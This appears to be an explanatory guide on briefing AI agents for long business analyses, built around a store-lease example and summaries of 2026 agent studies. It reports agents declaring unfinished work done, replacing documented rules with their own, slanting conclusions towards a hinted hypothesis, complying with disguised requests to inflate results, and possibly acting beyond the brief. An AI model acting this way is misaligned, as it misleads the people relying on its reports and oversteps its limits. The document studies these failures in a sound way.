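# Delegating long analyses to AI agents: stated objectives, plan review, checkpoints and critics

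## How a long delegated analysis goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps using tools such as search, files and code, with little or no human input between steps. People now give agents whole analyses, such as comparing suppliers, finding out why returns went up, or working out which sites to keep. The delegator is the person who hands over the analysis and will use the result, and the brief is the written request that starts the work.

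An agent can do each step of the job competently and still return something the delegator cannot use. Letter-following output satisfies the words of the brief but not the delegator's purpose in writing it. Local optimisation means doing well on the current step, or on the nearest measurable target, at the expense of the analysis as a whole. It often leads to letter-following output, but an agent can also produce such output by carefully answering a badly chosen request.

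### Two stores and a ranking

A hypothetical grocery chain has to decide which store leases to renew. The manager asks an agent to rank the stores by profit and tells it nothing else. Two stores rank lowest.

| Pounds per year | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported profit | −120,000 | −60,000 |
| Head-office overhead included in the costs | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Contribution without that overhead | 80,000 | −20,000 |
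| Profit won back through nearby stores after closing | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Net effect of closing | −30,000 | +50,000 |

Store A reports the larger loss, so the ranking makes it the obvious one to close. But 200,000 pounds of A's costs are its share of head-office overhead, which the chain would go on paying after the store had shut. Without that share A contributes 80,000. Closing it would give up the 80,000 and win back 50,000 from customers who moved to the chain's other shops, a net loss of 30,000. Store B costs the chain 20,000 a year even before overhead, and closing it would win back another 30,000, a net gain of 50,000. The ranking says close A first and the decision calls for closing B. (Redundancy pay, refitting and the cost of leaving a lease would complicate the sums without changing the point.)

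The ranking itself contains no error. Anyone who rechecked it against the accounts would find every figure right.

Four quite different failures could produce the same bad advice:

- The brief omits something only the delegator knows. The manager has the leases in mind and never mentions them.
- The agent fails to infer what the available material shows. The brief does mention the leases, and the accounts list head-office overhead on its own line, but the agent ranks the stores on reported profit all the same.
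- The agent loses the goal during a long run. It sets out to advise on the leases, spends a hundred steps reconciling conflicting profit figures, and delivers a reconciled profit table.
- The agent makes an ordinary error that later steps build on. It knows the right method, but an early table swaps the two stores' overheads. Every later step is sound, and closing A now seems to gain 130,000 pounds while closing B seems to lose 110,000.

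The distinction matters because a fix for one of these problems may not help with another. Recalculating the table would expose the swapped overheads but not the missing lease decision. A fuller brief would supply that decision, but the overheads would still be swapped.

Several research groups published failure analyses of long agent tasks in 2026. Their counts are only a rough guide to how often each of these four causes would affect a delegated business analysis, because their categories don't match the four causes and most of their tasks were web, software or desktop work.

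### What only the delegator knows

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the manager's brief. A user asks a database agent to show churned users, without defining churn. The agent treats everyone who has not logged in for 30 days as churned, but the organisation uses another definition, so the answer is wrong for the person who asked even if the query runs perfectly.

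The same study put numbers on its failure categories. It covered 3,132 runs by two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks that the researchers lengthened step by step. A language model then sorted the 1,995 failed runs into seven categories: environment, instruction, planning error, false assumption, catastrophic forgetting, history error accumulation and memory limitation. On a pilot set of 40 runs its labels agreed with a human annotator's at a kappa of 0.84, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect; two human experts agreed with each other at 0.61. Instruction failures made up 25.9% of the failures on operating-system tasks and 16.5% of all Claude's failures. (One figure caption attaches the same model-level percentages to two older models, which does not inspire confidence in the details.)

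The 25.9% covers both requests that lack something and requests that the agent half understood, such as an order to change file permissions for everything "except those of mine", so it is not a rate of omissions. The study's design, however, would tend to make omissions rarer, because the researchers started from tasks they had verified to be solvable, to keep ambiguity out.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) also removed tasks that stayed ambiguous after revision. Its benchmark has 108 computer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Only six require the agent to notice a gap or an inconsistency and raise it with a simulated user. In one, a visa application, the financial certificate on file shows 12,000 dollars but the programme costs 18,000. The agent stopped and asked for a new certificate in the better runs, but submitted the application as it was in weaker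 ones. Nobody screens ordinary briefs for ambiguity, so they presumably omit more than benchmark tasks do.

### What the material shows and the agent misses

Sometimes the instruction leaves out a fact that the agent can find in the files. *OSWORLD 2.0* labels 43 of its 108 tasks "implicit-state inference", meaning that they depend on information that the instruction does not state and no single obvious source supplies. In one of them, an employee asks the agent to file an expense claim, and the agent has to find the employee's personal details in a report submitted earlier.

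XLANG Lab and collaborators conclude that recovering such hidden information is one of current agents' worst weaknesses. Their raw scores give this little support. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.6% of the 43 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14.0%, no worse than their results on the whole benchmark. The researchers warn that raw scores are misleading here because a run can fail for an unrelated reason before the agent reaches the hidden fact. They base their conclusion on reading individual runs to judge whether the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it. This is a sensible way to look for causes, but it depends on judgement, and the size of the problem remains unclear.

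An agent can also misread information that is in plain view. In one case collected by Wang and colleagues, an agent was counting customer reviews in a shop's admin pages. It opened a report organised by product, saw that the report had 126 records, and gave 126 as the number of reviews. The same mistake is possible in the lease analysis, where a column headed "profit" looks like the answer but may reflect overhead charged by head office. The agent has to check how the accounts allocate overhead, because the manager may not know.

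### Losing the goal on the way

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, through actions that may each be reasonable locally. Commonly, an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found the key information. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits delegated analysis well. A thorough literature review is a means to a finished research project, but an agent may come to treat the review as the project.

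In one run from Wang and colleagues, the agent needed the total of a customer's latest cancelled order. It found the figure, $365.42, and planned to report it after visiting the video games category, but it kept navigating until it hit the 60-step limit. The researchers classified the failure as accumulated errors, though it would fit equally well as a lost goal.

Estimates of how often agents lose the goal vary widely. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 labelled 108 runs from each of four models with every label that applied, and people then checked the labels. "Planning or goal drift", which also covers plans that were inconsistent from the start, occurred in 41.7% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48.1% by GPT-5.5, 53.7% by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81.5% by MiniMax M3. Between 75% and 83% of runs stopped too early or declared the work done when it was not.

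Wang and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent stops applying a constraint it was given earlier, as a dominant bottleneck. But their appendix appears to leave only about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's for forgetting and false assumptions combined. Memory limitation, where earlier material no longer fits in what the model can read at once, accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's. The safest reading is that agents lose the goal often enough to plan for, though nobody has yet measured the problem well.

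Menon and colleagues had models manage a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing for lower emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction over the next ten steps, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, many models recognised the new goal and put new money into stocks that suited it, but did not sell the stocks they already held that didn't.

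If this carries over to analysis, a capable agent is more likely to follow the direction of existing work it is given, such as a half-finished workbook that someone built to answer last year's question, than to drift from its objective unprompted.

### Errors that later steps build on

Wang and colleagues give a database example that closely resembles the swapped-overheads case. An early intermediate table leaves out the filter for deleted records, all the later analyses reuse that table, and every result comes out too high. But their judge found this kind of failure in only 0.1% of failed operating-system runs and nowhere else.

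Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, report a very different picture, largely because they examined mistakes step by step, while Wang and colleagues asked what kind of failure made a run fail. Their 2,518 runs covered software repair, work in a computer terminal and, in 102 cases, bioinformatics data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run and, for the software and terminal tasks, checked a label of correct or incorrect on every step. Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes into fresh ones and ones that followed from an earlier mistake. Fresh mistakes fell from 58% of the total in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, when most mistakes followed from earlier ones.

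Agents seldom correct their first mistake. Of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, 69.5% never solved the task, and in 38.5% the agent never noticed the mistake. Without an error message, agents caught their own mistakes about one time in seven. In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a delegator who reads only the end of the record will usually see nothing wrong. About 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

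If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*, which falls quickly as the analysis gets longer. At 95% per step, the chance that every step succeeds is 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. At 99% per step, it is still only 37% for a hundred steps.

Real steps are not independent. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the jump probably comes from hard tasks and weak models, which produce clusters of wrong steps even when one error doesn't cause the next. If every step nevertheless followed the two software rates, 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run, almost the same as in the simple calculation. But 54% of twenty-step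 runs would contain no wrong step, against 36% under independence. The errors would be concentrated in fewer runs, with more errors in each on average. Catching the first error early is therefore more valuable than the simple formula implies.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that a later step offsets an earlier mistake, and it predicts a smooth decline that the benchmarks do not show. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and still completed 16.7% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes. Their rates dropped to about 5% on longer tasks, and neither completed any of the 17 longest. The groups are too small for the exact shape of the decline to mean much, but Wang and colleagues also saw success hold up for a while and then fall sharply. Newer models will have changed these rates, but it is less certain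 whether they have changed the pattern.

### Why models might behave this way

One hypothesis is that models trained on self-contained, automatically scored tasks learn to meet a stated criterion but get little practice in asking what it is for. Such a task already contains everything needed to score it, so the model gains nothing by asking the user a question. The evidence for this is indirect. XLANG Lab and collaborators observe that older benchmarks reward self-contained actions over long connected workflows, but that observation is about tests rather than training, and their study did not compare models trained in different ways.

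Another possibility is that models continue whatever pattern they see in the record they are given, which would explain why Menon and colleagues could induce drift by giving them the record of a run that had already drifted. They also found that ambiguity sometimes contributes. GPT-5-mini fell short of the goal under a looser instruction but followed it consistently once the instruction said that the budget included stocks already held. How a model keeps records may matter too. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents often kept early findings only in compressed reasoning, which had lost the exact details by the time they were needed. The agents also spent under 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

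The best-supported explanation is a lack of feedback. The software agents studied by Rahman and colleagues overlooked 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message caught what they had missed. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had no comparable signal to confirm a fix and solved only 19% of their tasks. In the bioinformatics runs, which were the closest in the study to a delegated analysis, agents tended to miss their mistakes and leave them uncorrected. The lease analysis has no failing test either. A spreadsheet raises no error when it ranks stores by the wrong kind of profit, so a person or a second agent has to provide the feedback.

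### Designs for handing over the work

Each design compared here supplies such a signal at a different time. A stated objective is a passage in the brief that names the decision the analysis serves and what would change that decision. It is meant to prevent omissions and may also help an agent keep to the goal later.

Many briefs will remain underspecified, meaning they leave open a choice that affects how useful the result is. The agent can ask the delegator for information the brief omits, or it can investigate the files to draw inferences it would otherwise miss. If it investigates, it can then declare its framing, meaning the choices that turn a loose request into a definite problem, such as what to measure and by what standard. In a plan review, the delegator reads, edits and approves the agent's plan before the work starts, so both omissions and missed inferences can be caught while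 they are easy to fix.

A checkpoint is a planned pause at which a person inspects what the agent has done and may redirect the agent. It is meant to catch a lost goal, or an early error before it spreads. A second agent can do some of the checking as a critic, judging whether a plan or result is good and fit for its purpose. Critics are suited to catching lost goals and missed inferences. A verifier, which may be a model or an ordinary program, tests particular claims or outputs against evidence, data or rules, so it is suited to catching ordinary errors.

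The remaining choice is how much autonomy to give the agent, meaning how much work it does between points where a person must act. More autonomy saves the delegator time but lets any of the four failures run further before anyone sees it.

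## Stating the decision the analysis serves

The manager who asked an agent to rank stores by profit had the leases in mind but didn't mention them. Such omissions are common. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. In 56 of them, the opening request lacked something that turned out to be necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have used the project and any results or errors so far to infer 52% of the requirements that users added later. The other 48% had to come from the user. The true share may be higher, because an annotator who has read the whole session probably finds requirements easier to infer than the agent did.

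A stated objective is an attempt to supply some of that information before the work starts.

### What to write

Six questions cover most of it, and each usually takes a sentence.

- What decision will the analysis inform? "Understand store performance" is a topic. "Decide which leases to renew" is a decision.
- Who takes the decision, and when? A committee that meets in two weeks cannot use a three-month customer survey.
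- What are the options? An agent that doesn't know a three-year renewal is possible will compare only keeping and closing.
- What finding would change the choice? This is the hardest question and the most useful one, because it tells the agent what to measure.
- What is out of scope?
- Which instructions are fixed, and which are the delegator's guesses about how to do the work? Most briefs mix the two without marking them.

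For the grocery chain, the result might look like this:

> Our property committee meets on 12 March to decide which of the nine store leases that expire this year to renew. For each store, it can renew for ten years, renew for three, or let the lease lapse. We would let a lease lapse if the chain would earn more without the store, counting customers who would move to our other shops. Please recommend an option for each store and tell us what would change your recommendation. Leave out new sites and rent negotiations. Two instructions are fixed: use last year's management accounts, and do not contact landlords or store staff. The rest is my best guess. I had thought of ranking the stores by profit, but use another measure if it suits the decision better.

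Several analytical choices change as a result.

| Choice | "Rank the stores by profit" | With the decision stated |
|---|---|---|
| Stores covered | All of them | The nine with expiring leases |
| Measure | Reported profit | Change in the chain's yearly profit if the store closes |
| Head-office overhead | Included | Left out, unless closing would reduce it |
| Customers who would move to other shops | Ignored | Estimated |
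| Period | Last year | The three or ten years of a new lease |
| Result | A ranked list | An option for each store, with the figure that would change it |

The manager does not have to know how the accounts treat overhead. Head office costs the same with or without Store A, so an agent that asks whether the chain would earn more without the store has a reason to exclude overhead. Stating the decision would also give a careful agent reason to consider customers moving to other shops, even if the manager had forgotten about them, though the agent would still have to do that thinking itself.

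Some delegators can't answer all six questions. Those who don't yet know what would change their choice should say so in writing. The agent can then set out what each option depends on, instead of inventing a standard and applying it without telling them.

### Commander's intent

Armies have long had to direct people who are out of reach and facing events nobody foresaw. The practice of telling them the purpose of a task along with the task itself goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. English-language doctrine calls this purpose the commander's intent.

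The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* (1997) divides every mission into a task and the reason for it. It ranks the reason higher, because a change in the situation can make the task obsolete while the reason still holds. The manual suggests adding the reason to the task with the words "in order to", and gives the example of controlling a bridge in order to stop the enemy escaping across the river. If the enemy finds a ford upstream, a unit that knows only its task will keep holding the bridge, because it doesn't know that it should move to the ford. An agent told only to "rank the stores by profit" also lacks the reason for its task, so it may keep to the ranking even when another analysis would serve the decision better.

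The manual also recommends keeping the statement short, because people cannot act on an intent they can't remember. Brevity matters less for an agent, which can reread its brief. But Marine officers share years of training with their commanders, so much can be left unstated. An agent has only the brief, the files and whatever it learned about businesses in general, so its stated objective needs more particulars, such as the options and the date, than an officer's might.

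### Information that could change the choice

The question of what finding would change the choice comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard (1966) argued that how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities.

The standard measure compares the average payoff from choosing with and without knowing a fact. Let *a* be an option, *x* the unknown fact and *u*(*a*, *x*) the resulting payoff. Without knowing *x*, the best choice is the option with the highest average payoff, max E[*u*(*a*, *x*)]. Someone who learns *x* first can pick the best option for each value of *x*, which gives an average payoff of E[max *u*(*a*, *x*)]. The difference is the most that learning *x* can be worth. It is never negative, and it is zero when the same option is best for every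 value of *x*.

Store A contributes 80,000 pounds a year before overhead. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that closing it would win back 50,000 a year through the chain's nearby shops and a 30% chance that it would win back 110,000. Closing would then change yearly profit by −30,000 or +30,000, an average of −12,000, so the chain should renew the lease. If the chain knew the true figure, it would close the store in the second case and gain 30,000 a year. Knowing the figure is therefore worth up to 0.3 × 30,000 = 9,000 pounds a year, and a customer survey could pay for itself if it costs less than the total of that amount over the lease.

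The same survey at Store B wouldn't change this decision. B loses 20,000 a year before overhead, so closing it helps even if no customers move to another shop. A more accurate split of head-office costs wouldn't change the decision either, because neither store's choice depends on it. An agent that spends a hundred steps reconciling the profit figures makes them more accurate but doesn't improve the lease decision. The agent can only see this if it knows what the decision is.

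Real information is rarely perfect, so it is usually worth less than this maximum, and few delegators will write down probabilities. A rough version of the test is still useful. Before starting a piece of work, the analyst can ask which results would change the recommendation, and skip the work if none would.

### How people brief colleagues and AI systems

People seem to know how to write this way for one another. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, Google DeepMind, all experienced users of agents. Each participant chose a project that would keep a new team member busy for a few months, then wrote one brief for a human colleague and one for an AI. They had 20 minutes to write each, and the order varied between participants.

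Participants' briefs averaged 175 words for colleagues and 346 for AI. For a colleague, participants described the goal and why it mattered, suggested directions and left questions open. For the AI, all 16 specified the outputs in detail, eight listed the sources to use, and seven said when it must stop and report. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose an elaborate system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would pick something simple that suited the team. A participant planning a home renovation said that if he were briefing a person, he would keep only the first two paragraphs of his brief, which explained his motivations.

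Participants typically gave the motivation in their briefs for both people and AIs. One designer's AI brief consisted of the entire human brief followed by a page of rules. Participants doubted that an AI would draw the right conclusions from a stated purpose, so they tried to draw those conclusions in advance.

The study shows what experienced users believe, but not whether they are right, because nobody ran any of these briefs. Their beliefs also date from the time of models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. Petridis and colleagues suggest that future systems offer rough drafts, small test runs and agreed check-ins to help people who start without a clear idea of what they want, but have not tested these ideas either.

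Exhaustive instructions for an analysis are only as good as the delegator's grasp of the problem. If a manager mistakenly believes that profit ranking is the right method and spells it out in ten careful steps, the agent will follow them and rank the stores by profit.

### What agents do with an incomplete brief

Liu and colleagues tested what agents can do when the person writing the brief has such a partial understanding. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 tasks: 40 in software engineering and 24 research questions that involve collecting data or making a decision. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The agent can discover all five from the code, records or experiments, but the opening request covers none of them in 39% of the tasks and never more than two. A language model plays the person making the request, who does not know the other requirements and may be wrong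 about the cause of the problem.

An agent works under one of three conditions:

- Literal: the agent receives the incomplete request, and its standing instructions tell it to treat that request as the complete specification. They forbid it to infer further requirements from the project, and add that "Broader motivation does not authorize additional work".
- Partial: the agent receives the same incomplete request, with standing instructions to treat the owner's messages as evidence about the project, to inspect the records and to run experiments.
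- Full: the agent has the same standing instructions as in the partial condition, but the request spells out all five requirements.

In the literal and partial conditions, the agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the simulated owner describes one problem the work caused, such as a customer being charged twice, but doesn't know which requirement the work failed to meet. In the full condition, the agent submits once.

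The benchmark reports success, the share of tasks on which the agent met all five requirements, and score, the share of requirements it met. The table gives success for three of the eight models the researchers class as frontier, and the range across all eight.

| Success, % of tasks | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi-K3 | MiMo-v2.6-Pro | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, first submission | 3.1 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 0–18.8 |
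| Partial, first submission | 10.9 | 21.9 | 28.1 | 3.1–28.1 |
| Partial, after four submissions | 29.7 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 23.4–62.5 |
| Full, one submission | 64.1 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 60.9–82.8 |

On the first submission, each of the eight models' success rates was 53 to 67 points lower with the partial brief than with the full one. So these models could usually do the task, but with the partial brief they often did not find out what it required. Four small open models, also tested, failed most tasks even with the full brief, so their results are of little use for judging how well they infer missing requirements. Letting an agent write a plan first did not close the gap between the two briefs.

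Agents that treated the request as evidence scored 15.7 to 34.1 points higher on their first submission than agents that took it literally. With five requirements per task, that is roughly one or two more requirements met. The gain in finished tasks was smaller, between 1.5 and 19 points. Scores changed by only a few points in repeat runs with two of the models, so chance does not explain the difference. But the literal condition is an unusually strict comparison, because it forbids the agent to infer anything. An agent with ordinary instructions already infers something, so adding "treat my request as evidence" to an ordinary brief is unlikely to raise scores by 16 to 34 points.

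The research tasks are closer to a delegated analysis, and the results were worse. With the full brief, the eight models completed an average of 49% of the research tasks, against 89% of the software tasks. With the partial brief, no model completed more than two of the 24 research tasks at the first attempt, and treating the request as evidence raised scores by between 2.5 and 21.6 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of evidence available. When software breaks an unstated requirement, something the agent can run will often fail. In a research task, unstated requirements concern things like ranges, controls and budgets, and the agent has to find them by reading. Choosing the wrong kind of profit for a lease decision is a mistake the agent would also have to find by reading.

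Feedback helped, but agents made limited use of it. After the first submission, the eight models fixed 37% to 59% of the problems the owner reported by the next submission, and at most 18% of the unmet requirements that nobody had yet reported. Of the requirements behind reported problems, 40% still failed two submissions later, though the same models met 84% of that group when the full brief stated them. An owner reports a symptom, and an agent can fix it without meeting the requirement behind it. In one task, the owner saw that a response had ended without releasing its connection. The underlying rule also covered responses that failed or that the caller abandoned halfway, and fixing the reported case left the others broken. In the lease analysis, the manager might object that Store A is profitable before overhead. An agent that removes overhead from Store A's figures but not from the other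 stores' resolves the complaint but makes the ranking worse.

The researchers also read 100 failed runs from the partial condition and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Of 100 failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made up its own rule in place of one the project documented, and kept to it | 25 |
| The agent's own test run showed the violation, and it changed nothing | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case and left the rule unmet | 11 |
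| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement the agent had already met | 4 |
| The agent got stuck in a loop, ran out of room or otherwise broke down | 24 |

The first five causes account for 72 runs and concern how the agent handled evidence about the requirements. Most of the breakdowns came from the small models. The agent failed in 25 runs because it preferred its own idea to what the project documented, and in only ten because it deferred to a mistaken owner. So an agent that reads beyond the brief can still fail by reading too little of the project or by trusting its own conclusions too much.

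### Whether the purpose itself makes the difference

TiGanEval supports reading an incomplete brief carefully, but it does not test stated objectives, because no condition adds or removes a sentence about what the work is for. The full and partial conditions differ in whether the request spells out the requirements, while the literal and partial conditions use the same request but differ in how the agent is supposed to read it. The drop of 53 to 67 points still gives a rough ceiling on how much a statement of purpose could help these models on these tasks, since such a statement is unlikely to help more than a complete list of requirements would.

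One task described in detail suggests that stating the purpose may fall well short of that ceiling. The owner of a small computer estate asks for a nightly check of its settings and explains what it is for. The check should give the duty operator a list of newly detected changes to work through at seven each morning, and provide one compliance figure per environment for a review on Mondays. Even so, four models met between one and three of the five requirements at the first attempt. A model that met only one requirement met all five when it had the full brief. The purpose gave an agent good reason to ask, for example, whether a change that lasts a week should be listed once or seven times, but the answer was in the records and the weaker runs did not look it up. This is a single task, and nobody ran it without the stated purpose.

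No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of stating the decision in the brief for a long analysis. The nearest is *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which compared texts written from prompts that were identical except for an exhortation about how important the competition was and how necessary it was to perform well. Across seven models and four writing tasks, texts written with the exhortation won 76.8% of paired comparisons. They won 84% for essays and about 81% for grant abstracts and incident reports, but only 62% for translations. A short addition to a prompt can evidently change the quality of the result, but this one asked for effort and gave no information about the task, so an agent given a similar exhortation might still rank the stores by profit, only more carefully.

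The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could give an agent the same accounts twenty times with the bare request and twenty times with one extra sentence about the leases, then count how often it recommends closing Store A under each version. Until someone does this at scale, the case for stating the decision rests on the logic of the lease example, people's long experience of delegating to each other, and indirect evidence that agents perform much worse when requirements go unstated.

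### Slanting the result towards a hoped-for answer

A delegator who explains what an analysis is for may also reveal what they want it to find. Language models tend to agree with their users, so a manager who writes "we need to make the case for closing Store A" might well get an analysis that favors closing it. Experiments from 2026 show that this can happen, but that the risk depends heavily on what the brief asks for.

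In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question on which 73 research teams had earlier disagreed. Claude Code and Codex each analysed the same survey data 20 times under each version of the prompt. When the prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed in the effect, the average estimates barely changed. The number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases small enough to be due to chance.

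Another version of the prompt told the agent to try different defensible methods and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex did so in five, up from three. Claude Code's estimates had barely changed, so the bias arose when it drew a conclusion from them. In the ordinary runs, ten of Claude Code's 20 conclusions quoted a rule it had set beforehand, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. With the instruction to select, only two did. Twelve of the runs with that instruction had no explicit rule in their plans, and at least ten of those concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

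In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked a language model to report on summaries of study results. They framed the request in four ways: neutrally, with a request for honesty, with an instruction to be brutally critical and look only for flaws, and with an instruction to make the strongest possible case that the findings mattered. They ran each framing 30 times with each of four kinds of result, producing 480 reports. Another language model judged whether each report's conclusion was wrong or only its tone was off.

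The model did not invent favourable findings when asked for a favourable case, and the judge found only five reports in the whole set that made a result look better than the data allowed. When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 reports written under that request erred in the other direction. In most of them, the model declined to claim an effect and then expressed too much confidence that there was none. The critical framing led the model to cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 reports and to misstate the result of the small study in 21 of 30. (The abstract says that the errors were concentrated in two combinations and omits this third one.) Tone shifted much more widely, so a report can reach the right conclusion and still give the reader a wrong impression.

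Disguised requests may be the most worrying kind. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues (2026) in which two coding agents analysed published datasets that showed little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, treating them as misconduct. But when a request described searching through alternative models as a way to report uncertainty, they complied and their estimates became inflated.

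None of these experiments tested a brief that states a decision without favouring an answer, but they suggest that a brief should include the options and leave out the manager's preference. "The committee will decide whether to renew the lease on Store A" does this. "Show the committee why we should close Store A" gives the preferred answer, and words like "confirm", "justify" and "build the case for" have much the same effect. Asking the agent to attack the case for closing is no remedy, given what brutal criticism did to a genuine effect.

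Before the agent sees any results, the brief should also state what finding would change the choice. Rules like this tended to be missing from Claude Code's slanted runs. Suppose the brief says that a lease should lapse only if the chain would earn more without the store. If the agent then finds that Store A contributes 80,000 and that closing it would win back 50,000 elsewhere, recommending closure would contradict the brief. The manager can check the recommendation by comparing the two numbers. The evidence for this safeguard is only correlational, because Alizadeh and colleagues did not assign runs to have a rule or go without one.

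An agent can also pick up a preference from the files, since the agents that Menon and colleagues studied often continued in the direction of earlier work. If the folder contains last year's memo on closing Store A, it seems sensible to remove the memo or tell the agent that it does not settle the question.

### Going further than the instructions

An agent that knows the purpose may do things nobody asked for. If it knows the leases are at stake, it could email a landlord to ask about terms, or correct what it takes to be an error in the accounts. Within the analysis, it might replace the manager's method with a worse one of its own.

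TiGanEval provides evidence of the last of these risks but does not show how often agents take unwelcome actions. In the 25 failed runs where the agent made up its own rule, it went beyond the request and reached the wrong result. But the benchmark gave agents little opportunity to do harm outside the project, and the nightly check allowed them to edit only one file. It is still unknown whether stating a purpose makes an agent more likely to overstep.

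Forbidding all inference would hurt performance. Agents in the literal condition, which did this, scored 15.7 to 34.1 points lower than those in the partial condition. It makes more sense to let the purpose guide what the agent measures, reads and recommends, while a separate list governs what it may do to anything outside the analysis. In the lease brief, the manager marks the ban on contacting landlords and staff as fixed and the profit ranking as a guess. The message about the nightly check contained the same two kinds of instruction. The owner ordered one shared file left alone, and he described the existing method of comparison as "roughly what I mean already".

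Similarly, the US Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) expects subordinates to follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer fit the situation, and then to act within the commander's intent and inform the commander. An analyst agent can report in a sentence or two. If it departs from a guess in the brief, it should say so and explain why. If a fixed instruction seems to defeat the purpose, it should raise the conflict but keep following the instruction. It can also deliver what the delegator originally asked for, when that takes little work. A profit ranking takes a few minutes once the accounts are open, and putting it beside the recommendation shows the manager that the two differ on Store A, and why.

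## Settling what the brief leaves open

The manager's brief now includes the decision, the options and the finding that would change the choice, but not the rent that landlords want under the new leases. Every brief has gaps like this, and the agent has three good ways to deal with one. It can ask the manager, look for the answer in the files, or make an assumption and tell the manager what it assumed and how the result depends on it. Often it just picks an answer without checking or telling the manager.

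### Ask, look it up or assume

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the work. At last year's rent, Store A contributes 80,000 pounds a year, and closing it would win back 50,000 elsewhere. The chain would lose 30,000 a year by closing the store, so the agent should recommend renewing. If the rent rises by more than 30,000, the recommendation changes. A rise of 40,000, for example, would leave the chain 10,000 better off without the store. It is therefore worth asking the manager what rent Store A's landlord wants, since the manager may have the landlord's letter and the brief forbids the agent to contact landlords.

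"Should I show profit before or after tax?" is a useless question if all stores are taxed at the same rate. The answer would change most of the figures but none of the recommendations, because the tax shrinks gains and losses in the same proportion.

The agent shouldn't ask the manager questions it can answer itself, even important ones. For example, the conclusion about Store A depends on whether reported profit includes head-office overhead, but the agent can check this in the accounts, which list overhead on its own line.

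An assumption makes sense when the gap is minor, when nobody knows the answer, or when the manager can't be reached in time. For the rent, the agent could write, "I assumed new rents equal last year's. If Store A's rises by more than 30,000 pounds a year, I recommend letting the lease lapse." The manager can check that in seconds. "Assumes current rents" is much less useful because it doesn't show that a recommendation depends on the assumption.

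In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a formula that captures most of this. They had a language model rate each detail in a task for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and guessability (could the agent infer it from context?), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. A detail's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). They used the scores to choose which details to delete from tasks, but the formula also works for choosing which questions to ask. The new rent scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The tax question scores 0 because nothing depends on it, and the overhead question scores 0 because the agent can find the answer. The formula leaves out how disruptive it would be to interrupt someone, so for a gap that scores 0.5, the agent may be justified in asking a manager who is at her desk, but only in stating an assumption if she is on a flight.

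### Choosing without telling anyone

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that a data-science task leaves its framing open. The study took tasks with clear instructions and made an ambiguous version of each. People and language models then checked the ambiguous versions against four criteria. One was that at least two readings stayed plausible given both the instructions and the data. Another was that choosing between them would change something a competent analyst does.

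In 51 pairs, the open choice was which quantity to predict. In one original task, the agent must predict the number of bicycle rentals each hour. In its twin, the rentals column is named "val_1", a decoy column is named "val_2", and the instructions refer only to a "value". The decoy holds the same numbers in a different order, and the researchers tuned it so that the other columns would predict it about as well as they predict rentals. Studying the data therefore gives an agent little help in choosing between the two.

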